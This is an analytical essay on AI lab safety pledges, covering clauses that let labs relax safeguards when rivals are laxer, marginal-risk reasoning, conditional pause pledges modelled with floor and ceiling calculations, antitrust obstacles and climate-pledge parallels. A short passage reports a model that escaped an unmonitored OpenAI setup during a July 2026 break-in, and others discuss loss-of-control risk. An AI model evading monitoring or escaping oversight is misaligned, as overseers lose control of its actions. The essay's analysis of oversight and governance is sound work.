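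A common measure would help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of the internal figures he published. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

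The scores aren't comparable between companies. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and perplexity is an average per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 760 units. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores are 0.76 and 0.61. The second model would seem to have gone well past OpenAI's danger window, although it is no better than the first.

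Scoring per character would solve this problem but not the others. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. Pachocki notes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to performance on tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step while its perplexity stays the same. At best, perplexity would show roughly which lab is ahead, but not whether a rival's model can help someone build a weapon.

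### Are its safeguards really weaker?

Williams and colleagues expect labs to underestimate their rivals' safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons. Others don't show in a model's behaviour, and two companies can reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Labs also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly judge whether a rival's are equivalent. A lab under competitive pressure may also easily overrate its own precautions and underrate everyone else's.

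The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows the opposite error. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered all runs with tools. It had left the model that escaped unmonitored because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. Before the break-in, an outsider might reasonably have assumed that OpenAI monitored any powerful model that could use tools. A competitor that trusted OpenAI's safeguards in June would have been wrong and could hardly have known it.

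Incident reports are therefore some of the best evidence about a rival's safeguards, but they go out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI disclosed the gap, it had already made monitoring mandatory for training its more capable models with tools. In November, it reported monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. A competitor that had relaxed its monitoring in August, citing OpenAI's lapse, would have copied a weakness that OpenAI was already fixing.

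OpenAI's clause handles this problem fairly well. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, which implies that it would have to tighten its safeguards again when the other developer does. The clause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 contained no such promise.

Labs sometimes let others evaluate them. OpenAI and Anthropic collaborated on a safety evaluation in 2025, and Williams and colleagues think that such work could support these comparisons. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents. It gave each company a private report and released non-public evidence only with the companies' approval. METR therefore probably knows more about how the four compare than any of them does. However, the project covered agents that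 deliberately cause harm inside a company, so a lab would not learn much from it about a rival's safeguards against terrorists.

If a competitor had wanted to loosen its cyber safeguards in autumn 2026 because of OpenAI's models, it could have answered the question about capability by citing OpenAI's own announcement. But it would have had trouble showing that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker. OpenAI was tightening them, and it released GPT-6 Cyber in November only to a small group of vetted customers, as Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

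### Would total risk stay the same?

The labs argue that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival has none, and in some cases the argument holds. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, and everyone who wants to misuse one knows this, a second company's refusals will mostly inconvenience honest users. The company could reasonably ask why it should spend money on precautions that don't make the world safer.

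But the argument depends on how many people would actually switch. Suppose that 100 would-be misusers rely on model A, whose safeguards stop all of them. Model B is equally capable and has no safeguards, and 70 of the 100 would switch to it. If A's developer removes its safeguards, all 100 get help instead of 70, which exposes the world to 30 more. In general, if *N* people rely on A and a share *s* would switch, the number of extra people who get help is:

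*N* × (1 − *s*)

This is zero only if everybody switches.

Williams and colleagues name two conditions that determine the share of misusers who switch. The first is *awareness* that B would help them. Misusers may lack it because information about a model's dangerous abilities isn't always public, and some will stick with a famous model even if an obscure one is more dangerous. The second is *low switching costs*. These are probably low in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can require computing power and technical skill. In the example, perhaps 80 of the 100 know about B and 70 of those manage to switch.

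OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in its safeguards. An auditor needs that announcement, but misusers would also learn from it that OpenAI's model had become easier to misuse, and it might lead them to the rival, whose safeguards are even weaker.

A third condition is that misusers gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. Suppose that anyone with one unguarded model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and anyone who uses both has a 1.5 percent chance.

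| Situation | Expected disasters |
|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards, and 70 people use B | 70 × 1% = 0.70 |
| A drops them, and everyone uses one model | 100 × 1% = 1.00 |
| A drops them, and the 70 who know B use both | 70 × 1.5% + 30 × 1% = 1.35 |

In the last case, risk nearly doubles, and more than half of the increase comes from the 70 people who already had B. Under the labs' argument, these people are irrelevant because B would have helped them anyway.

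Misuse is the most favourable case for the labs. As already noted, harm from accidents such as bad medical advice grows with the number of people who use a careless model. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, because this danger doesn't depend on a malicious user choosing between models. If one model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event, two independent models have a combined chance of:

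1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or 1.99 percent

The second developer has almost doubled the danger, even though its model is no worse than the first. With ten such models the chance is 9.6 percent. These figures make the simplifying assumption that the models fail independently. The second model adds less danger if the models would all fail for the same reason at the same time, and more if escaped models would exchange code or strategies, as Williams and colleagues fear.

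The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the whole concept of marginal risk. In the discussion below it, one side points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each developer's share of the total risk can't be very small. The other side imagines three developers that each independently have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them bring the total risk to 96 percent, and the third raises it to only 99.2 percent. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, even though its model is extremely dangerous. If each developer's chance were 1 percent, the third would add 0.98 points, which is nearly all of its own risk.

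Both sides have a point, but the example should worry anyone who relies on marginal risk. The risk a developer adds looks small compared with the danger it would pose by itself only when other developers are already close to causing a catastrophe.

Even a lab with good estimates would have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. OpenAI says that relaxing must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" increase, but neither company gave a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. A lab that calls an increase small should at least say how many additional expected deaths it means.

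### How much proof each clause demands

The standards of proof differ between companies, and within a single document.

| Clause | What the lab has to establish | Standard in the text | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weakening condition | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | "rigorously confirm" | Safeguards stay up |
| OpenAI's ordinary safeguard review | How much risk other companies' models already pose | "any public evidence" of their safeguards | Unclear |
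| Anthropic's lead scenario | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | "clear evidence" | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic's scenario of careful rivals | Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risks | "strong evidence" | No duty to delay |
| Google DeepMind's security levels | For example, that its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | None | Unclear |

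"Rigorously confirm" sounds like the highest standard. OpenAI probably can't meet it at the moment, because it says it doesn't know whether other labs keep comparable standards.

But the same framework gives OpenAI another way to relax its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews whether the safeguards for each new model are sufficient and considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", judged on whatever public evidence exists about other companies' safeguards. This part of the framework doesn't require rigorous confirmation or an announcement, and it doesn't require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. If the committee thinks competitors have already made the world dangerous, it could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the formal clause. OpenAI may not intend this, but the text allows it, and an auditor who checks only the formal clause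 would miss it.

Anthropic's current policy has no weakening condition, but the company can similarly decide to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models pose risks anyway. If it concludes that industry-wide risk is high and relies on this argument, its Risk Report must cover what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also discuss the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary one. The policy sets no standard of proof for the comparison, but these rules would still give an auditor much more to examine than OpenAI's internal review does.

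When a lab is unsure whether a rival's conduct has met the condition, it should keep its safeguards under a weakening condition, but it does not have to add the extra measure under a strengthening one. So a lab that hopes to relax its safeguards has a reason to search hard for evidence that a rival is careless, while a lab that would rather avoid an extra duty has a reason not to look. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its scenarios apply and will have to use its best judgment. An auditor should therefore ask what the lab did to find out, including which rivals it considered and whether it asked them for evidence, and should give little weight to a claim that there was no strong evidence if the lab did not look for any.

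The imbalance would remain even with perfect information, because one careless rival can trigger a weakening condition, while Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals requires all of them to be careful. Suppose there are five rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful. The chance that all five are careful is 33 percent (0.8⁵), so the chance that at least one is careless is 67 percent. The weakening condition would be met about twice as often as the strengthening one, and each new competitor would widen the gap.

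### One defector and many small steps

Williams and colleagues argue that comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards even if every lab assessed its rivals perfectly. One careless company could lower standards at all the others, because it sets their baseline. As soon as OpenAI's clause appeared, critics objected that it allowed this kind of adjustment (Fortune, 2025).

Errors make such a race more likely. Suppose six labs apply the three-question test honestly, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it may relax its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶). Once a lab has relaxed its safeguards by mistake, the others can correctly conclude that a competitor has weaker safeguards.

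A lab might act before the competitor releases anything, since neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's old one required a release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the danger they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage only slightly. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and one company dropped to 20, every other company could keep the same promise with a score of 21. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully raise overall risk is a stronger protection, and it should prevent most of that drop if the company applies it honestly.

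Companies also have reasons to keep their safeguards when a rival drops its own. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that companies with good safeguards may be ahead when regulation arrives. A company that recognises a danger and then removes its protection against it may also find it harder to defend itself in court. So one defector might not lead the others to follow, particularly if its laxity causes a visible accident.

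The other form of erosion can happen without any lab defecting. Each lab makes small changes that it can honestly defend, and their effects compound. If every change raises total risk by 5 percent, fifteen of them will more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Six labs could reach that total with two or three changes each.

Whether an assessor notices a gradual rise in risk depends on the baseline. If each release adds 5 percent, an assessor who compares each new model with last month's releases will see only a 5 percent increase every time, but one who uses a fixed baseline from 2023 will see when the risk has doubled. Alaga and Chen make this argument in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (cited by Williams and colleagues as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*). They fear that each model will look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.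 They recommend that developers say which baseline they use, share more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptably high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns about shifting baselines and finds that developers still choose theirs inconsistently. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, has warned of "risk creep" too, according to Williams and colleagues.

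The gradual version seems the more serious problem to me­thodical auditors, because they would have no single bad decision to point to.

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A lab could cite this as a precedent for considering what others have built. But GAMAB sets a minimum that newcomers must meet, whereas a weakening condition lets a company lower its safeguards towards those of its laxest competitor.

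In a closer parallel to the AI labs, people in biosecurity sometimes argue that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk. Those laboratories, however, are strictly regulated. *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory with poor security and a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 percent a year. Few people would accept that risk just because other laboratories were equally careless.

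Courts have also dealt with harms that several companies cause together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when any two would have been enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that he would have become ill anyway. If only marginal harm mattered, no owner would be responsible, so some courts would hold all five liable.

### Has a lab ever used such a clause?

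The main documents show no sign of a company lowering a safeguard because a rival was laxer. Anthropic's policy and its log of changes record no such case, and in the policy Anthropic describes the situation it fears as one that has not yet arisen. Williams and colleagues mention no example from any company. OpenAI's August post describes stricter safeguards after its own failures, and in November the company said it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own standards.

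How much can be inferred from this silence depends on the company. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its formal clause, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't used the clause, but not that its committee has ignored rivals in ordinary reviews. Google DeepMind has made no such promise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify deployment decisions by how much risk a model adds relative to competitors, and the paper lowered Google DeepMind's score for this reason. At Meta, a rival's model could keep a safeguard from ever applying, and Meta would then have nothing to announce.

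An auditor should look for these comparisons in Anthropic's Risk Reports and in the documents that other labs publish with each new model. If those documents contain none, the auditor can ask the lab whether a competitor's model affected its decision, and record a refusal to answer as a gap in the evidence.

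## Working out what pledges deliver when each lab waits for the others

An auditor can check the condition in a lab's pledge against its rivals' conduct if the rivals have already decided what they will do. This doesn't work when the rivals' pledges are conditional too, because each lab may be waiting for the others. The auditor then has to consider all the pledges together and work out which outcomes would let every lab keep its pledge.

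### The floor and the ceiling

Lab A now has a more exact condition and two new rivals, B and C. Each lab makes a pledge about how many days it will wait before using a new model to help build the next one. A will wait 14 days whatever the others do, and 60 if B and C each wait at least 30. B will match whichever of the other two waits less, up to 60 days. C will wait 60 days if A and B each wait at least 30, and otherwise promises nothing.

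Each pledge is a rule that turns the other labs' waits into the lab's own. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three waits in days, the rules are:

*a* = 60 if *b* ≥ 30 and *c* ≥ 30, otherwise 14

*b* = the smaller of *a* and *c*, up to 60

*c* = 60 if *a* ≥ 30 and *b* ≥ 30, otherwise 0

Newspapers would probably report the maximum, 3 × 60 = 180 days. The *floor* is how much of this the labs will deliver even if none of them trusts the others. To calculate it, an auditor starts from the unconditional parts (14, 0 and 0), works out what each rule requires, and repeats with the new numbers until they stop changing. Starting from each lab's maximum instead gives the *ceiling*.

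| Starting point | Start (A, B, C) | End (A, B, C) | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional parts | 14, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 0 | 14 |
| Everyone's maximum | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 180 |
| Unconditional parts, after C withdraws | 14, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 0 | 14 |
| Everyone's maximum, after C withdraws | 60, 60, 0 | 14, 0, 0 | 14 |

At the floor, B and C each don't wait because the other doesn't, and A waits only its 14 days. At the ceiling, each lab's wait satisfies the conditions of the other two. No lab breaks its pledge in either case, so the same three pledges are consistent with total waits of both 14 and 180 days. If C withdraws from the ceiling, the total falls by 166 days, far more than C's own 60, because B then has no reason to wait and A has no reason to wait beyond its 14 days.

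The method works whenever no lab does less because the others do more. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, every outcome in which all the labs keep their pledges then lies between the floor and the ceiling. The method would fail for a free rider, a lab that relaxes as soon as its rivals slow down.

### Would the labs really prefer to slow down together?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is literally true, conditional pledges are worth very little, because each lab does best by defecting even when all the others cooperate. A lab that makes a conditional pledge is claiming to be in an *assurance game* instead, where each player would rather cooperate as long as the others do, but doesn't want to be the only one.

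Suppose a lab values a joint slowdown at 4 points, racing while the others slow down at 3, a general race at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If the lab thinks the others will slow down with probability *q*, it can expect 4*q* points from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Slowing down is better only if *q* is above two thirds. So even a lab that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown will race if it puts that probability at only 60 percent. If racing while the others slow down were worth 5 points instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the lab would race even if it were certain the others would slow down.

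The labs may not know which game they are in. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expects that it would join a verified slowdown, but it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a developer that carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. Verification matters because cheating might be worth 3 points instead of 5 if the other labs would notice it within days and resume work.

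### An expected value and the guess behind it

It is tempting to combine the floor and the ceiling into a single number. If *p* is the probability that the labs act together, the expected total is:

14 × (1 − *p*) + 180 × *p* = 14 + 166*p*

An optimist who puts *p* at 50 percent gets 97 days, and a sceptic who puts it at 5 percent gets about 22, even though both use the same pledges and the same calculation. Each percentage point in *p* adds 1.66 days, so the guess at *p* contributes much more to the optimist's figure than A's actual promise does.

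There is little evidence to base the guess on. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. That is only one failure, from a time when the labs had less reason to worry about their own models, so we can hardly use it to decide whether the right figure today is 5 percent or 30.

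Running the calculation backwards is more informative. Someone who claims that these pledges are worth 90 days is assuming a 46 percent chance of joint action ((90 − 14) / 166), and an auditor can ask them to defend that figure. The auditor should publish the floor and ceiling in any case, because the labs in the example will deliver either 14 days or 180, not the average of 97.

### Getting from the floor to the ceiling

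The labs can all reach 60 days by agreeing to start at 30 each on the same date. That meets A's and C's conditions, so both move to 60, and B follows. If the labs start at 29 each, neither condition is met and the total falls back to 14.

One lab can't do this alone. If only A waits 60 days, B still matches C's wait of zero days, and C still sees that B isn't waiting. But any two of the labs can bring in the third if they both wait 30 days and keep doing so until it responds. Anthropic makes a similar point about a unilateral pause, saying it would be possible immediately but would mostly change who is ahead.

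Labs can also write better pledges. The table shows how several changes affect the example. Each change is made to the original rules unless otherwise noted in its row.

| Change | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 180 |
| C waits half as long as the longer of the other two | 28 | 120 |
| C waits 60 days if at least one other lab waits 14 | 88 | 180 |
| As in the row above, and A asks for only 14 days from each of the others | 180 | 180 |
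| Every lab waits one day longer than the shorter of the other two, up to 60 | 180 | 180 |
| A law requires everyone to wait 29 days | 87 | 180 |
| A law requires everyone to wait 30 days | 180 | 180 |

With *partial matching*, C replaces its all-or-nothing clause with a promise to go half as far as the more cautious rival. This doubles the floor, because C now responds to A's 14 days, but lowers the ceiling. An auditor may well prefer it, since the higher ceiling was never guaranteed.

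*A lower participation threshold* has a larger effect. If C requires only one partner and only 14 days, A's unconditional promise triggers C's pledge. C then waits 60 days, B matches A at 14, and the total is 88 days. C does most of the waiting, which is a good reason for it not to offer this. If A also accepts 14 days, the total rises to 180 without any lab having to trust another.

A more elegant pledge is to wait one day longer than the shorter of the other two labs' waits. Starting from zero, all three labs wait one day, then two, and so on up to 60, and no lab ever waits more than a day longer than its rivals already have. Real delays come in training cycles that last months, so the waits could take a long time to build up, but the example shows how little unilateral risk the labs would have to accept.

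Economists have studied rules like these for public goods. *Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) argued for a common carbon price that countries would accept if others did too. If everyone follows B's rule and matches the lowest offer, a high offer is safe, because nobody has to do more than the least willing participant. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tested a more flexible mechanism, in which participants offered to contribute a certain amount if the total reached a certain level. Contributions compared favourably with those in an ordinary voluntary scheme. However, the experimenters could make sure that people paid what they had offered, and nobody enforces AI labs' pledges in this way.

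A small drop in how much labs can verify can undo an agreement that every lab is honouring. Suppose each lab can confirm only 80 percent of the days its rivals wait, and counts only those. A and C still wait 60 days each, B matches the 48 it can confirm, and the total is 168. If the labs can confirm only 70 percent, B waits 42 days, A and C can confirm only 29.4 of those, and the total falls to 14.

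Law is the most dependable way to increase what the pledges deliver, because it raises every lab's unconditional part. In the example, a legal minimum of 30 days would trigger conditional pledges worth another 90. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei arguing that regulation is the most effective way to slow the industry because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the US government could already require this of American companies with essentially no further preparation.

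But a national law would not cover foreign labs. If C were abroad and had made no pledge, a 30-day law for A and B would deliver 60 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

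### Coordinated pausing

The pledges in the example are circular because each lab responds to what the others do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from GovAI, avoid most of this problem by having the labs respond to a dangerous model instead. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
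3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

A failed test obliges every participant in this scheme to pause at the same time, so none needs to wait and see whether its rivals have paused. Among participants who keep to the scheme, the floor and the ceiling are therefore the same. The scheme also specifies that, during a pause, developers stop training and deploying the models concerned, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Developers could not recall a model whose weights they had already published, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not open-source frontier models.

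The difficulty then lies in the definitions. Alaga and Schuett want a very high danger threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they leave it to others to set one and don't define which models count as "similar". If OpenAI's rivals had belonged to such a scheme when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, they would presumably have had to pause similar models, but each could have argued that its model was different.

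The labs would also have to join. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which the pause relies on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. Only the legal version makes joining compulsory. In the others, a lab could make its membership conditional on everyone else's, so the labs could end up waiting for each other to join. Still, joining once is easier to coordinate than negotiating a pause during a crisis.

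### What the labs have said they would do

Anthropic's June 2026 essay contains the clearest conditional statement about slowing down. The company writes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that developers around the world had really stopped, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Felstead reads this as a company "publicly stating that it is prepared to halt development" of its most lucrative products. The text is weaker than that, because "expect" is not a promise and Anthropic doesn't specify how long the slowdown would last or how many rivals would have to join. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but proposes none of these for its own pause. An auditor therefore can't calculate the maximum slowdown, and the minimum is zero.

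The same passage also contains some unconditional promises. The Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that published the essay, promises to research and help build the systems that a credible pause would need. It also promises to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies over the following months and publish the results. These promises are modest, but an auditor can check them without knowing what OpenAI or Google is doing.

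OpenAI's conditional pledge to stop competing is much older. Under the "Assist Clause" in its charter, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI has no measurable criteria for which projects qualify or how close they are. OpenAI could therefore decide that no rival ever qualifies.

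The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 attracted more attention. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,224. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

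The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and none of their employers promised to. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which endorses the request, also describes it as preparation for future coordination. The letter raises neither the floor nor the ceiling in the calculation. It could make the ceiling easier to reach if the government builds the tools, and it may have made each lab a little more confident about the others.

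Chief executives have mostly agreed that slowing down is necessary without saying by how much. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording and had discussed with the White House the "need" to pace development. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Musk said only "Dario is right", which an auditor can't code as a pledge.

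One exchange that weekend did work like a matching rule, with one lab moving first and another following. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic unconditionally to embedded evaluators but left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Within about a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Neither company pledged a specific number of days of delay, however, and evaluators burden a lab much less than a long delay would.

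Later statements may have lowered the ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after a June essay from Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The two are compatible if Amodei means a general halt and the June essay refers to a short, verified one. But an auditor who had counted a pause in Anthropic's ceiling should now ask whether the company still expects to join one.

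### Does such a pledge ever have to be kept?

Critics say that a lab can safely promise to pause if all its rivals do, because at least one of them never will. The promise brings good publicity, and the lab can blame somebody else when no pause happens. Fortune (2026) called a coordinated pause unlikely with three of the main labs approaching stock market listings, and noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its own only a week before the June essay. The worked example supports the critics' main point, since C's refusal alone takes the total to 14 without A or B breaking their word.

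A conditional pledge can still be useful even if it triggers nothing immediately. In an assurance game, labs race partly because they doubt one another. If a lab needs to be two thirds sure that its rivals will hold back before it does the same, and is only half sure, a few credible statements could change what it does. Negotiators also need to know who would accept a deal before they can draft one, and conditional pledges help show this. A lab that held back alone could easily lose its lead without slowing anyone else.

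O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he did so because he agrees with it and that the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but an insincere lab could have published the same sentence as Anthropic. It would risk almost nothing if it were confident that some rival would refuse. Rivals who understand this will not become much more confident of Anthropic's sincerity when they read the sentence.

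The reply is right about conditional pledges in general, but vague ones deserve less credit than it gives them. A lab can make its pledge more believable by doing something that would be wasteful if it never intended to pause. It could state the length of its delay and name the rivals whose participation it needs, so that backing out would be obvious. It could also pay for verification or let in evaluators before anyone else does. By this standard, Anthropic's September commitment is a better signal than its June statement, because Amodei describes evaluators as the key step in making any slowdown verifiable. Lotz (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic has since delayed some training without waiting for its rivals.

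### Antitrust limits

Even labs that trust one another might not be legally allowed to agree to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits and harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, since rival labs would be promising one another to hold back products.

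Felstead finds that the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. A pause required by statute would be the safest, because complying with a statute does not count as conspiracy.

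Unfortunately, the features that move labs from the floor to the ceiling are also evidence of an agreement. Felstead lists commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defecting. Even a public offer to stop if others do could become risky once somebody accepts it. He makes a similar point about OpenAI's Assist Clause. A promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision, but helping a rival presumably requires the rival's consent.

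Safety might not be an adequate defence. When engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves, the Supreme Court rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some research collaborations but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow time-limited pauses in response to specific dangers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions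 in 2004, so the labs cannot apply for one there.

Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse", and The American Conservative predicts a cartel that protects Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Their suspicion is reasonable, since three leading labs that each wait 60 days keep their relative positions and save money on the race. Felstead, who wants more cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption. A waiver that covers only pauses after a failed test, with an outside auditor and published terms, would be much harder to abuse than a general permission to discuss speed.

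Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but a lab can also use it as an excuse. The Department of Justice will review a specific proposal on request and tell companies how it would apply the law. If a lab says it would slow down if antitrust law didn't prevent it, an auditor can ask whether the lab has submitted a proposal and what the department replied.

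## What climate pledges and carbon credits show about baselines

Governments have been making conditional climate pledges for decades, and have often measured their targets against projections that did not come true. They publish their pledges in tonnes and report their emissions, so outsiders can check both. Researchers have also estimated in hindsight what would have happened without the projects that sold carbon credits. An auditor of AI labs can learn from this work which errors to expect and their usual direction.

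### Targets with and without conditions

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Many poorer countries set an unconditional target, which they promise to reach by themselves, and a more ambitious conditional target, which they promise to reach only if they get outside support, usually finance or technology.

In its 2022 pledge, for example, Indonesia projected emissions of 2,869 million tonnes in 2030 under business as usual. It promised to cut this by 31.89 percent (about 915 million tonnes) unconditionally and by 43.20 percent (about 1,240 million tonnes) with international support. A newspaper could truthfully report a 43 percent cut, although about a quarter of it depends on other countries' money.

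These are strengthening conditions, but they are easier to check than conditions on a rival's safeguards, because a donor can usually show that it has paid.

The European Union's climate pledge for 2020 was closer to those of the AI labs. The EU promised to cut its emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. It never judged that they had met these conditions, and kept its formal target at 20 percent. Yet its emissions were about 24 percent below the 1990 level by 2019 and about 31 percent below it in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. Other countries' conduct had little to do with these cuts, so an auditor who looked only at the final figure might wrongly conclude that the EU had carried out its conditional offer.

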